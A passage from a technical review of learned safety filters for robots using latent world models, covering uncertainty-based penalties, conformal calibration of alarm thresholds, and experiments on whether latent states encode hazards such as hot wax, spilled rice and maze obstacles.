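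Their filter, UNISafe, treats a prediction as a failure if the model has too little data to make it. In place of the failure classifier's output $\ell(z)$, it uses

$$\min\big\{\ell(z),\;k(u_{\max}-u)\big\},$$

where $k$ is a positive constant and $u_{\max}$ is a threshold set from held-out recordings. The result is negative if the state is a known failure or if $u$ is above the threshold. The rest of the safety value calculation is unchanged, so the fallback policy learns to steer away from unfamiliar situations before it reaches them.

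UNISafe uses an ensemble of networks to measure lack of data without counting randomness. Each network predicts a distribution over the next latent state. The measure, $u$, is the entropy, or spread, of their combined prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. Suppose two networks each predict that a gremlin will turn left or right with equal probability. The combined prediction has one bit of entropy, and so does each individual prediction, so $u$ is 0. If one network instead predicts left with probability 1 and the other predicts right with probability 1, the combined prediction still has one bit of entropy but the individual predictions have none, so $u$ is 1.

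UNISafe measures uncertainty from the current state and action. In a test where every failure lay outside the recorded data, it missed 5 per cent of unsafe states and raised false alarms in 7 per cent of safe ones. A detector that used only the predicted state missed 44 per cent of unsafe states, because the world model represents unfamiliar situations as familiar states.

Seo and colleagues also simulated a robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without the top one falling off. They ran each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

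| What counts as failure | Succeeded safely | Failed | Neither | Actions filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Anything unlike a successful run | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Known failures and high total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| Known failures and high predicted randomness | 64% | 25% | 11% | 39% |
| Known failures and lack of data | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

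The filter based on total uncertainty failed slightly less often than UNISafe, but it left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty therefore mainly reduced needless caution. For tasks without images, CAP uses a measure like the one in the fifth row, the largest spread that any of its networks predicts, although its penalty is meant to cover the model's errors.

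A person used a real robot arm by remote control to pull blocks from a Jenga tower while UNISafe stopped erratic movements. When the researchers replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse, fewer ended in collapse with UNISafe than with the ordinary filter. The researchers acknowledge that predictions can be wrong even in familiar situations.

MUARL, a planner from *Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, uses less computation than an ensemble by training one network to output both kinds of uncertainty in a single pass, a technique called evidential deep learning. The planner constrains predicted cost and model uncertainty separately, each with its own multiplier. An engineer can therefore tell which of the two led it to avoid a plan, which CAP's combined total doesn't show. In a car navigation task, MUARL detected unfamiliar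 situations better than an ensemble did. On Safety-Gymnasium it incurred less cost than the model-free and model-based methods it was compared with, but that comparison alone doesn't show how much the uncertainty constraint contributed.

### Errors that disagreement does not reveal

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested whether disagreement reveals errors, using the recurrent type of world model found in Dreamer and four simulated control tasks. Five extra networks learned to predict the next latent state, and their disagreement was the measure of uncertainty. The researchers generated 50-step imagined rollouts, then ran the same actions in the simulator to measure the true error.

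The error grew as the rollouts went on, but disagreement among the networks did not. It stayed low in rollouts from familiar starting states, and it started high but soon fell to the same low level in rollouts from unfamiliar ones. Plots of the latent states suggest that the rollouts drifted towards situations common in the training data, where the networks agree, even though the real robot would have ended up somewhere else. The imagined rollouts also overestimated reward.

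Berger and colleagues did not measure predicted cost, but a similar drift could make a dangerous rollout look safe. A rollout that starts with the robot sliding towards a hazard might turn into ordinary driving after a few steps, with low cost and low disagreement. This is a direct problem for the camera-based version of CAP, which adds up the disagreement of one-step predictors along a rollout. It matters less for UNISafe's check just before an action, because that check starts from a real image and looks one step ahead. LAMBDA instead runs a separate rollout in each of its five models, but similar models could all drift in the same way.

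Cao and Bansal found the same weakness in their test with the slippery zone. UNISafe's disagreement score was no higher inside the zone than outside it, although the world model's predictions were wrong there. The networks had all learned from the same recordings of normal driving, so their predictions were wrong in the same way.

Their own filter relies on observed errors instead. At each step, it compares the latent state the world model predicted with the one the encoder infers from the new image. Recent differences set a radius, up to a fixed maximum, and the filter finds the lowest safety value within that radius of the next predicted state. Suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.30 and the filter intervenes at 0.15. If recent predictions were accurate, the radius is small, the lowest value nearby might be 0.27, and the filter allows the action. If they were inaccurate, the lowest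 value might be 0.05, and the fallback policy takes over. In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered, and the filter steered it away in time.

In a simulated task where an arm had to move a globe to a shelf without knocking over a vase, this filter had the fewest failures when the world model made only its ordinary errors. When the researchers changed the model's time step or delayed its images, UNISafe had fewer failures but often stalled because it classified so many states as unfamiliar.

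They also ran 480 trials on a real robot arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, replaying recorded throws with each of four filters. When the images were delayed, their filter rescued twice as many bad throws as the best alternative. The search raised the average computing time per step from about 18 to 40 milliseconds, which was fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times a second.

Cao and Bansal acknowledge that this kind of pessimism is reactive. The car had to start sliding before the filter could respond, so the method works best when a small, harmless error comes before the dangerous one. Disagreement can in principle give a warning before anything goes wrong.

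### When harm is where the model is certain

The strongest evidence against uncertainty penalties comes from Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*. A simulated robot had to cross a 10-metre square arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. It sensed distances with a 32-beam lidar that had a range of 5 metres, and any collision ended the episode. Its planner compared 50 sequences of ten actions and chose the one with the lowest

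$$d_{\text{goal}}+\lambda R,$$

where $d_{\text{goal}}$ is the final distance to the goal (a small penalty on large actions is left out here) and $R$ is a risk term. Wang kept the world model and planner fixed, tried four risk terms, and ran 200 episodes for each setting. The table gives the share of episodes that ended in a collision, along with how well each term separated collisions from safe steps.

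| Risk term | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=5$ | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model disagreement | 26% | 30% | 34% | 0.60 |
| Learned collision predictor | 26% | 16% | 14% | 0.97 |
| Time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% | not given |
| Distance to nearest obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% | 1.00 |

The rise from 26 to 34 per cent may be partly due to chance. If the two sets of episodes were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8 per cent of the time. Wang used the same layouts for both settings, which makes the comparison more precise, but reports a significance test only for the comparison between disagreement and the learned predictor. The safer conclusion is that the penalty did not help.

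Wang attributes this result to uncertainty and danger being in different places. Across about 50,000 states, the correlation between the networks' disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11 overall, 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones. Once the lidar detected a moving obstacle, the obstacle's path was easy to predict, so the networks made similar predictions. Disagreement was highest in open areas with little data. A planner that avoids those areas may route through a narrow gap between obstacles instead.

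The results are compatible with the first two premises, since disagreement may well have been highest where data were thin. But the inference from there to harm fails, because most collisions in this arena involve ordinary obstacles that the model predicts well. Better predictions did not help much either. One world model had half the prediction error of another, but the robot collided in a similar share of episodes using each model (12 and 14 per cent).

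But with $\lambda=0$, the objective of Wang's planner has no collision term, so the experiment uses uncertainty as a substitute for a cost prediction. LAMBDA and CAP predict cost and use uncertainty to raise the prediction. They can reject a plan that goes straight through a visible obstacle even when all the models agree, because their cost head can predict the collision. Wang did not test a planner with both a collision predictor and an uncertainty penalty, so the results do not show that raising a cost prediction under uncertainty is harmful.

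The two best results are also less surprising than they look. For the distance term, the planner calculates how close each path would come to the currently observed positions of the obstacles. Collisions are defined by that distance, so an AUC of 1.00 is nearly guaranteed. A robot with only a camera would first have to learn to estimate those distances.

The learned predictor is a better comparison with a cost head, but its AUC of 0.97 is puzzling. The paper lists its inputs as the robot's position, heading and velocities, plus the action, but no lidar readings or obstacle positions. The obstacles are placed randomly in each episode, so these inputs should contain little information about where the obstacles are. Either the predictor has an input that the paper doesn't list, or the AUC partly reflects something other than recognising obstacles. For example, if the cross-validation put steps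 from the same episode in both the training and test sets, the predictor could have memorised where that episode ended.

Wang's findings probably do not extend to unfamiliar situations. Wang trained and tested in the same kind of arena and limits the claim to partly observed settings with sharp cost boundaries. In Seo and colleagues' first car test, all the harm was in a region absent from the data. A collision predictor would have had no examples to learn from, but disagreement identified most of the unsafe states.

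Wang recommends testing any risk signal against recorded outcomes before using it, and rejecting it if its AUC is below 0.65. Disagreement would fail that test in the arena. The test is sensible for signals that have to detect known hazards, but it can't assess warnings about a kind of harm that has never been recorded. The block-plucking results suggest using both kinds of signal. Using known failures alone reduced the failure rate from 41 per cent to 30 per cent, using unfamiliarity alone reduced it to 28 per cent, and combining them in UNISafe reduced it to 20 per cent.

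## Setting the alarm threshold

The AUC measures only how well a predictor ranks cases. A safety filter has to accept or refuse each action, so a designer must also choose a threshold. Here, a high score means high risk, and the filter refuses any action whose score reaches the threshold. The same methods work for a safety value, where low numbers mean danger, if the sign is reversed.

### Ranking and calibration

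A predictor is calibrated if its outputs match real frequencies, so that 30 per cent of the cases it scores at 0.3 are harmful. A calibrated predictor can still be bad at ranking. If 2.5 per cent of steps are harmful, a head that outputs 0.025 for every step is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which steps are riskier. The head in the earlier example, trained with tenfold weighting on unsafe steps, overstates the risk but can still rank every step correctly.

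Calibrated probabilities make it easy to choose a threshold. If a collision is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the filter should stop the robot when the risk exceeds 1 per cent. If the filter used the weighted head with the same threshold, it would stop the robot at a true risk of about 0.1 per cent.

With a lower threshold, the filter catches more hazards but also refuses more safe actions. The table gives the share of safe actions refused in the maze where Mootz and colleagues tested their filters. One predictor receives only the ball's position and speed and the proposed action, so it cannot locate the block in the maze. The other also uses the image encoder trained on safety labels.

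| Target miss rate | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and speed only | 84% | 78% | 56% | 20% | 8% |
| With camera images | 28% | 25% | 16% | 7% | 4% |

### A threshold from held-out hazards

Mootz and colleagues set these thresholds by conformal calibration, which starts from a target miss rate $\delta$ and needs only a ranking, not calibrated probabilities. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, had already used it for driver warnings and robotic grasping. It has four steps:

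1. Collect $n$ harmful cases that played no part in training the predictor.
2. Compute their risk scores and sort them from lowest to highest.
3. Compute $k=\lfloor\delta(n+1)\rfloor$, which is $\delta(n+1)$ rounded down.
4. Set the threshold at the $k$-th smallest score.

With 499 hazards and a target of 2 per cent, $\delta(n+1)=0.02\times500=10$, so the threshold is the tenth smallest score. A new hazard that arises in the same way as the other 499 is equally likely to have any rank among the 500. The filter misses it only if its score is one of the ten lowest, which has probability 10/500, or 2 per cent. This argument uses only the order of the scores, so it holds however the predictor computes them.

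The number of recorded hazards limits how low the target can be. $k$ must be at least 1, which requires at least 49 hazards for a target of 2 per cent and 999 for a target of 0.1 per cent. Mootz and colleagues had 598 hazards, one from each calibration episode that contained a hazard, and used the eleventh smallest score. Their filters missed between 1.8 and 2.1 per cent of hazards in the test data.

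When unsafe examples are very scarce, holding some back to set the threshold leaves too few for training. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a simpler predictor. A person watches the robot and stops it when it acts unsafely, and the system later warns when the robot gets close to any state where the person stopped it. The same examples can both define the predictor and set its threshold, because the calculation compares each unsafe state with all the others. With 25 examples, the lowest miss rate this method can guarantee is 1/26, or about 4 per cent.

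### What the guarantee covers

The 2 per cent bound is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new hazards. A designer has only one calibration set, and if its hazards happen to be unusually easy to recognise, the threshold will be too high. Feldman and colleagues note that the true miss rate for a single set follows a Beta distribution. With 499 hazards and the threshold set at the tenth smallest score, the miss rate is between about 1.1 and 3.1 per cent for nine in ten calibration sets, and above 2 per cent for almost half of them.

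A designer who wants more certainty about one particular threshold can use the fifth smallest score instead, which leaves about a 3 per cent chance that the true miss rate exceeds 2 per cent. The basic guarantee requires the old and new hazards to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives guarantees about a single calibration set under the stronger assumption of independent draws from one distribution.

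The bound is also an average over kinds of hazard. In the maze, a filter whose latent state did not contain the block met the overall target but missed 15 per cent of the hazards that the block caused. Misses can also come in clusters. Luo and colleagues point out that this matters little to an individual driver, who rarely faces more than one imminent collision, but could matter to a company with a large fleet. In two sets of real driving data, they found little correlation between misses.

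The bound on the miss rate holds even for a useless predictor, but worse predictors cause more false alarms. With random scores, a filter with a miss rate of 2 per cent would block 98 per cent of safe actions. When Luo and colleagues deliberately used worse scores, false alarms increased but misses did not. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* reports that a calibrated filter that could not detect whether a bottle was full blocked most of the harmless pours from an empty one.

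### When a planner chooses the actions

This method's assumption of exchangeability is doubtful when a planner chooses the actions. The calibration hazards in the maze came from random pushes, whereas the planner pushes the ball towards a goal, perhaps faster and closer to the walls. Mootz and colleagues do not extend the bound to a planner's proposals, which they leave for future work. The collision rate in their planner tests does not show whether the bound held, because the bound applies to each hazardous proposal and an episode can contain several.

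The problem is worse if the planner uses the risk score to choose among its candidates. Suppose it considers 50 hazardous versions of a shortcut, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of scoring below the threshold. The version with the lowest score then has a 64 per cent chance of passing.

If the new hazards differ only slightly from the old ones, the bound weakens only slightly. Let $\rho$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves, for a different application, that the bound on the error rate rises by at most $\rho$. With a target of 2 per cent and $\rho=0.05$, the bound would be 7 per cent. However, a designer rarely knows $\rho$ for a planner. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes methods that reweight the calibration data to match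 the new cases, but the weights are hard to compute for high-dimensional data such as images.

A robot can also change how the people around it behave. Suppose a car uses conformal prediction to decide how much room to leave around a pedestrian's predicted path. If the margin is larger than necessary, the designer reduces it and the car drives more aggressively. The pedestrian then reacts differently, so data collected under the old margin no longer justify the new one. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) addresses this by recalibrating repeatedly as the controller changes.

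In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) also recalibrate after each round of driving, but add an allowance for the next policy change. If the calibrated margin is 1.2 metres and the new policy could shift the pedestrian's path by at most 0.2 metres, the car leaves 1.4 metres. This restores the guarantee for each round without assuming that people behave as before. However, it requires an initial policy that is already safe and a known limit on how strongly people react to the car.

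### Adjusting the margin during operation

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, do not assume exchangeability. Their filter, ACoFi, estimates the safety value of the task policy's proposed action and subtracts a margin. If the result is too low, a fallback policy takes over. After each step, the filter updates its estimate using the new image and records an error if the earlier estimate exceeded the new one by more than the margin.

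The margin is the $(1-\alpha_t)$ quantile of past overestimates. After each step, the filter updates $\alpha_t$ by

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the target error rate and $\lambda$ is a step size. With $\alpha=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.05$, an error lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which widens the margin, and a step without an error raises it by 0.01. Four steps without an error therefore offset one error, which keeps the long-run error rate from settling above one in five.

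Adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t=\alpha+\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\lambda T}.$$

When $\alpha_t$ is negative, the margin is infinite and no error is possible, so $\alpha_t$ cannot fall below $-\lambda$. The last term is therefore at most $(\alpha_1+\lambda)/(\lambda T)$. If $\alpha_1=0.2$, the error rate over 1,000 steps is at most 20.5 per cent, regardless of the order in which the data arrive or how the robot chose its actions.

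This guarantee covers only the average error rate, so the errors could all occur during one dangerous manoeuvre. The average also includes steps taken by the fallback policy, which ran for about 42 per cent of the time in one test. If every error occurred while the task policy was in control, that policy's error rate could reach about 35 per cent.

ACoFi still relies on the learned safety value. It counts an error when two successive outputs of the same network disagree, so it doesn't count a hazard that the network fails to recognise both before and after the step. The fallback policy isn't guaranteed to be safe either. Cao and Bansal use adaptive conformal inference to set the search radius in their filter, but they count errors in the world model's predicted latent states. Their guarantee covers that radius, and the safety value within it can still be wrong.

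Huriot and colleagues tested ACoFi on the camera-based CarGoal2 task in Safety-Gymnasium. On average, the learned safety value was negative for 287 of 1,000 steps without a filter, 140 with a fixed-threshold filter and 36 with ACoFi at $\alpha=0.2$. The car reached 5.9 goals per run without a filter and 1.2 with either filter. The safety figures come from the filter's own network rather than a count of real contacts, so they are weak evidence that ACoFi prevented more harm.

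### Conformal bounds inside a planner

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal bounds to construct a plan instead of to check a finished one. The planner, SLS², first allows for errors in the world model. Recorded transitions are used to calculate how large a region around each predicted latent state must be to contain the true state with probability $1-\delta/T$, where $T$ is the number of steps in the plan. For a ten-step plan with $\delta=0.1$, each region has at most a 1 per cent chance of missing the true state, so the chance that any of them misses is at most 10 per cent.

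The planner projects these regions forward in time, allowing for the corrections the robot will make along the way, to form a tube of latent states that the robot might reach. The whole tube has to stay within the range of familiar states and on the safe side of a failure classifier by a margin. Nath and colleagues set that margin from held-out images of violations, much as a filter designer sets an alarm threshold.

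In one simulated test of the planner, an arm had to move a cube without raising its gripper above 9 centimetres. In another, two arms had to move a rope over a bump without touching the bump. The table gives the share of runs without a violation.

| Method | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|
| No safety constraint | 0% | 54% |
| Latent safety filter | 0% | 37% |
| Calibrated classifier, no tube | 31% | 69% |
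| Calibrated classifier and tube (SLS²) | 94% | 100% |

The last two rows use the same classifier and margin, so comparing them shows that a calibrated threshold may achieve little by itself. A planner looking for the lowest-cost path tends to go right up to the limit, where a small prediction error can cause a violation. The safety filter's result is less informative because the filter did worse than no filter on the rope task, which suggests that its safety value was poorly trained.

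SLS² does not assume that the world model's predictions are accurate, but its guarantee still assumes exchangeability, so the prediction errors during planning must resemble those in the calibration data, which did not come from the planner's own runs. Keeping the tube among familiar states makes this more plausible but does not ensure it. The theorem also guarantees only that the robot stays inside the tube, not that the classifier labels the states there correctly.

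Nath and colleagues weaken the guarantee further by setting the permitted failure probability to 0.4 for the rope task. The theorem then guarantees only a 60 per cent chance of staying inside the tube if that probability applies to the whole plan, and nothing if it applies to each of the ten steps. The perfect safety record on the rope task is therefore evidence that the planner was conservative in practice, and the formal guarantee explains little of it.

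## Whether the latent state contains the hazard

Calibration affects how many hazards a filter misses, but it cannot add information that the latent state lacks. If the latent state does not encode where an obstacle is, a predictor that takes only that state as input cannot reliably predict a collision with the obstacle, however well it is trained.

### Same latent state, same decision

The proof is short. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the latent state that the encoder produces in a real situation $x$, and let $r$ be any predictor that takes only the latent state and a proposed action $a$. Suppose the action is harmful in situation $x$ and harmless in situation $x'$, but $\Phi(x)=\Phi(x')$. Then

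$$r(\Phi(x),a)=r(\Phi(x'),a),$$

because the inputs are identical. If the predictor calls the action safe, it misses the harm in $x$. If it calls the action harmful, it raises a false alarm in $x'$.

Mootz and colleagues, who use this argument in their maze study, point out that the information can be lost at the sensors or in the encoder. If the sensors give the same readings in both situations, no encoder can tell the situations apart, but if the readings differ and the encoder discards the difference, another encoder could keep it.

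A world model with memory can use past observations to infer hidden properties. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) simulates a finger pushing an object whose mass, drag and stiffness do not show in any single image. A series of images of the object gliding freely is enough to recover its drag almost exactly, because drag determines how quickly it slows down. Stiffness barely affects the motion, but touch readings improve estimates of it.

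Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, construct a system in which no monitor can detect that the latent state is missing something, even by checking whether the world model's predictions keep failing. In a simplified version, the latent state contains a quantity $z$ but not a second quantity $w$, and the robot is safe as long as $1-z-w$ is at least 0. The hidden quantity $w$ doubles every second and has no effect on $z$.

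If $z$ stays at 0, the robot is safe forever when $w$ starts at exactly 0, but becomes unsafe after about 6.6 seconds when $w$ starts at 0.01. The latent states and actions are the same in both runs, and the world model predicts them perfectly. A filter that checks for prediction errors, like Cao and Bansal's, would therefore find none.

This failure requires a hidden quantity that does not affect the latent state, keeps growing, and reduces the robot's safety without limit. If $w$ stayed between −0.1 and 0.1, the robot's true safety could be at most 0.1 lower than at $w=0$. A designer could then add 0.1 to the filter's safety margin, plus an allowance for errors in the world model. *Latent Safety Filters* calls this largest hidden drop in safety the fiber defect. In tests on a simulated cart balancing a pole, the fiber defect, unlike the world model's prediction error, indicated which encoders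 gave a useful safety bound.

### Wax and rice

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy tested a real robot arm whose sensors leave out something relevant to safety. They distinguish estimation gaps, where the observations do not show whether the robot is violating the constraint now, from prediction gaps, where a violation is visible once it happens but cannot be forecast reliably from the observations.

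To study the estimation gap, Kim and colleagues had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and keep the wax below 72°C. A colour camera shows some melting but not the temperature, which an infrared camera shows directly. The researchers trained one world model on colour images and another on both colour and infrared images, using 180 recordings of a person lifting the pan by remote control. They built a latent safety filter on each model. The task policy left the pan on the hotplate, so the filter had to override it.

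The filter lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials with both cameras, but failed to lift it in 17 of 20 with only the colour camera. The main problem was the fallback policy, which usually left the pan where it was, rather than late detection. On average, the colour-only filter intervened when the infrared brightness of the wax was 0.59, well below the limit of 0.75.

A test of the world models' predictions suggests why. Both models predicted 16 steps ahead without new images, and a classifier labelled the results. The colour-only model missed about 18 per cent of violations and the two-camera model about 20 per cent. But the colour-only model raised false alarms in 17 per cent of safe cases, compared with 0.4 per cent for the two-camera model. In one example, it predicted that lifting the pan would overheat the wax. Such predictions give a fallback policy little training signal in favour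 of lifting.

A simulated car shows the same problem more clearly. The car heats up inside a hot region, but in colour images it looks burnt only after it leaves. A filter that used only colour images stopped the car inside the region, where it never looks burnt, and the car overheated. A filter that also used infrared images drove the car out in time.

In the test of the prediction gap, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The colour camera showed any spilled grains clearly but not whether the bottle was full, which a touch sensor on the gripper gave information about. Kim and colleagues used a task policy trained to spill and ran it 50 times with a full bottle. Before each block of 16 actions, the world model predicted how high the probability of a spill would get during the block.

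The colour-only model gave a probability below 0.2 to more than half of the blocks that caused a spill, while the model with the touch sensor did so for only one.

### Measuring what an observation reveals

To detect an estimation gap before using a robot, Kim and colleagues estimate the mutual information between an observation $X$ and the safety label $Y$. This is the amount by which the observation reduces uncertainty about the label:

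$$I(Y;X)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the label and $H(Y\mid X)$ is the entropy that remains once the observation is known. They train a simple linear classifier, called a probe, on the encoder's output and use its cross-entropy loss in place of $H(Y\mid X)$. Dividing the result by $H(Y)$ gives a score of 0 if the probe learns nothing about the label and 1 if it can always identify it.

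If 10 per cent of images are unsafe, the label's entropy is 0.469 bits. A probe that gives every image a 10 per cent probability of being unsafe has a loss of 0.469 bits and scores 0, although calling every image safe would be 90 per cent accurate. A probe with a loss of 0.365 bits scores 0.22.

| Task and sensor | Information score | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour camera | 0.22 | 87% | 63% |
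| Wax, infrared camera | 0.80 | 97% | 98% |
| Rice, colour camera | 0.96 | 99% | 99% |
| Rice, touch sensor | 0.22 | 84% | 69% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the probe's accuracy on safe cases and its accuracy on unsafe cases. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The colour camera's accuracy of 87 per cent on wax looks respectable because most images are safe. If 10 per cent of the images were unsafe, 87 per cent accuracy and 63 per cent balanced accuracy would mean that the probe missed about 68 per cent of the unsafe ones.

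A low score doesn't prove that the information is absent, since a linear probe can miss a pattern that a larger network would detect. The probe also takes only the encoding of the current observation as input, so the score doesn't reflect what the recurrent state stores from earlier steps, such as how long the pan has been on the hotplate.

The score also doesn't measure prediction gaps. On the rice task, the colour camera scores 0.96 because it shows spills that have already happened. The touch sensor scores only 0.22, but adding it is what made spills predictable. Kim and colleagues therefore also measure how well each world model predicts safety 16 steps ahead. Averaging this test over all cases can still hide the problem. On rice, the colour-only model missed 6.1 per cent of violations and the model with touch missed 5.7 per cent. The difference was probably small because most of the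 test cases were easy. When the two models disagreed, the one with touch was right about three times as often.

### Two remedies and their cost in caution

One remedy is to add the missing sensor to the robot. For the wax task, Kim and colleagues instead used an infrared camera only during training. Their world model takes only colour images as input, but it is trained to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared image.

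With this training, the colour-only filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The information score did not improve (0.15), as expected, because the colour images contained no more information about temperature than before. The model did get better at predicting the outcomes of actions. Its F1 score over 16 steps, with safe cases as the positive class, rose from 0.899 to 0.943, about halfway to the two-camera model's 0.986.

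The colour-only filter still could not detect when lifting was necessary. It intervened at an average infrared brightness of 0.52 (standard deviation 0.21), whereas the filter with both cameras intervened at 0.70 (standard deviation 0.07). If a task needed the wax hot, the colour-only filter would lift the pan too early and at unpredictable moments. Every trial also required a lift, so a policy that always lifted the pan immediately would have had the same perfect record.

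*PIGDreamer* (Huang, 2025) applies a similar idea to safe reinforcement learning. During training, its world model and critics use extra information that the agent won't have later. The agent outperformed existing safe methods.

For the rice task, Kim and colleagues kept the world model unchanged and calibrated the alarm threshold on 50 recorded spills, with a target miss rate of 12 per cent. This gave a threshold of 0.02 for the colour-only filter and 0.24 for the filter with touch. They then ran each filter 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one.

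| Filter | Poured from full bottle | Poured from empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 14% | 18% |
| Colour camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both filters came close to the target for full bottles. The colour-only filter allowed pouring at nearly the same rate whether the bottle was full or empty, as the proof predicts for situations it cannot distinguish. Calibration made this filter safe by making it refuse 82 per cent of harmless pours. Adding touch reduced that to 40 per cent, which is still high.

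### Counting overlap

In both cooking tasks, the colour camera's images lacked information about the hazard. Mootz and colleagues studied the case where the camera shows the hazard but the encoder may discard that information. They wanted to measure how many safe actions a filter must refuse because of the latent state, using only recorded actions labelled safe or harmful.

Two recorded latent states are almost never exactly equal, so similar latent states and similar actions are grouped into cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a harmful action.

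| Cell | Safe actions | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 9 |
| D | 0 | 10 |

Cells B and C contain both safe and harmful actions, and they hold 50 of the 100 safe actions, so the overlap is 50 per cent. A filter that makes one decision per cell can refuse the harmful action in B only by also refusing the 30 safe ones. To accept none of the recorded harmful actions, it must refuse B, C and D, which means refusing at least 50 safe actions. If the designer tolerated the single miss in B, a miss rate of 5 per cent, the filter would refuse only 20 per cent of the safe actions.

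One harmful action can make every safe action in a large cell count toward the overlap. The overlap also depends on cell size, and it would be 0 for any encoder if every recorded action had its own cell. The measure is therefore useful for comparing encoders at the same cell size, but its absolute value means little. An ordinary classifier can also treat actions in the same cell differently, so it may refuse far fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests.

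### Three ways to use safety labels

Mootz and colleagues compared three designs in their ball maze, where only the camera images show the position of a randomly placed block.

The planner latent comes from a world model trained without safety labels. The jointly trained latent comes from the same kind of model with an added loss, given a weight of 1, for predicting whether an action is harmful. The safety latent comes from a separate, smaller encoder that learns only from the safety labels and the ball's braking time. In each design, a classifier reads the latent state and the proposed action, and conformal calibration sets its threshold for a miss rate of 2 per cent.

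| Measure | Planner latent | Jointly trained latent | Safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The scene pairs are the most direct evidence about what each latent state contains. In each of the 600 pairs, the two scenes have the same ball position, speed and action, but the block is in a different place, which makes the action harmful in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the planner latent always gave both scenes the same decision. It refused both in 484 pairs, a false alarm in each, and accepted both in the other 116, a miss in each. The filter made all these errors because the encoder had discarded the block, which was plainly visible in its input.

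The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) says that showing a latent state preserves hazards requires at least probes of the latent state, the share of hazards detected, and interventions. Moving only the block is such an intervention, and it is more informative here than the refusal rates. A classifier given the exact positions of the ball and block refused 26 per cent of safe actions, more than the classifier on the safety latent. A classifier given only the ball's position and speed refused nearly twice as many safe actions as the classifier on the planner latent, although neither could locate the block. Refusal rates therefore depend on how easily a small classifier can use the information, as well as on whether the information is present.

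Collisions were slightly more common with the safety latent than with the planner latent, and least common with the jointly trained latent, at 1 per cent. But the filters on the planner and jointly trained latents permanently stopped the ball in over 60 per cent of the episodes with a reachable goal, which gave it fewer chances to hit anything.

These results come from one simulated maze and one type of world model. Mootz and colleagues trained the planner latent and the jointly trained latent only once each, so another training run could give somewhat different results. The safety encoder also has a different architecture, learns from braking times as well as labels, and doesn't have to serve any other purpose. It kept information about the block and the others largely did not, but the experiment doesn't show which of these differences was responsible.

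### Does a cost loss put the hazard there?

SafeDreamer uses the jointly trained design, on the premise that the cost loss will make the encoder keep information about hazards. Adding such a loss barely helped in the maze, but SafeDreamer reached almost zero cost on several camera-based tasks, which would be very hard if its latent state left out the hazards.

The most likely explanation is image reconstruction, which SafeDreamer uses and the maze model does not. The maze model learns to predict its next latent state and to infer the pushes applied to the ball from the latent states at the start and end of a sequence, a technique from *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026). A block that the ball doesn't touch helps with neither task, so the encoder can leave it out without doing worse on either. A model trained to reconstruct the image must encode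 the block to reproduce it accurately.

SafeDreamer's results fit this explanation. Besides the PointGoal1 test without reconstruction, described earlier, Huang and colleagues show predicted videos of up to 45 steps in which the robot steers around obstacles. *Underwater C3-JEPA* (2026) gives some support from work on an underwater salvage robot. A world model with reconstruction and object labels estimated joint angles with roughly half the error of one that had neither, though the object labels may account for part of the gain.

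Reconstruction is less helpful for small hazards. An obstacle that covers 4 by 4 pixels makes up 0.4 per cent of a 64 by 64 image, so leaving it out hardly affects the reconstruction loss. *TaskSense* (2026) notes that world models based on reconstruction do much worse when the relevant objects fill only a small part of the image. The model would then have to rely more on the cost loss to encode the hazard in the latent state, so the weight given to that loss would matter.

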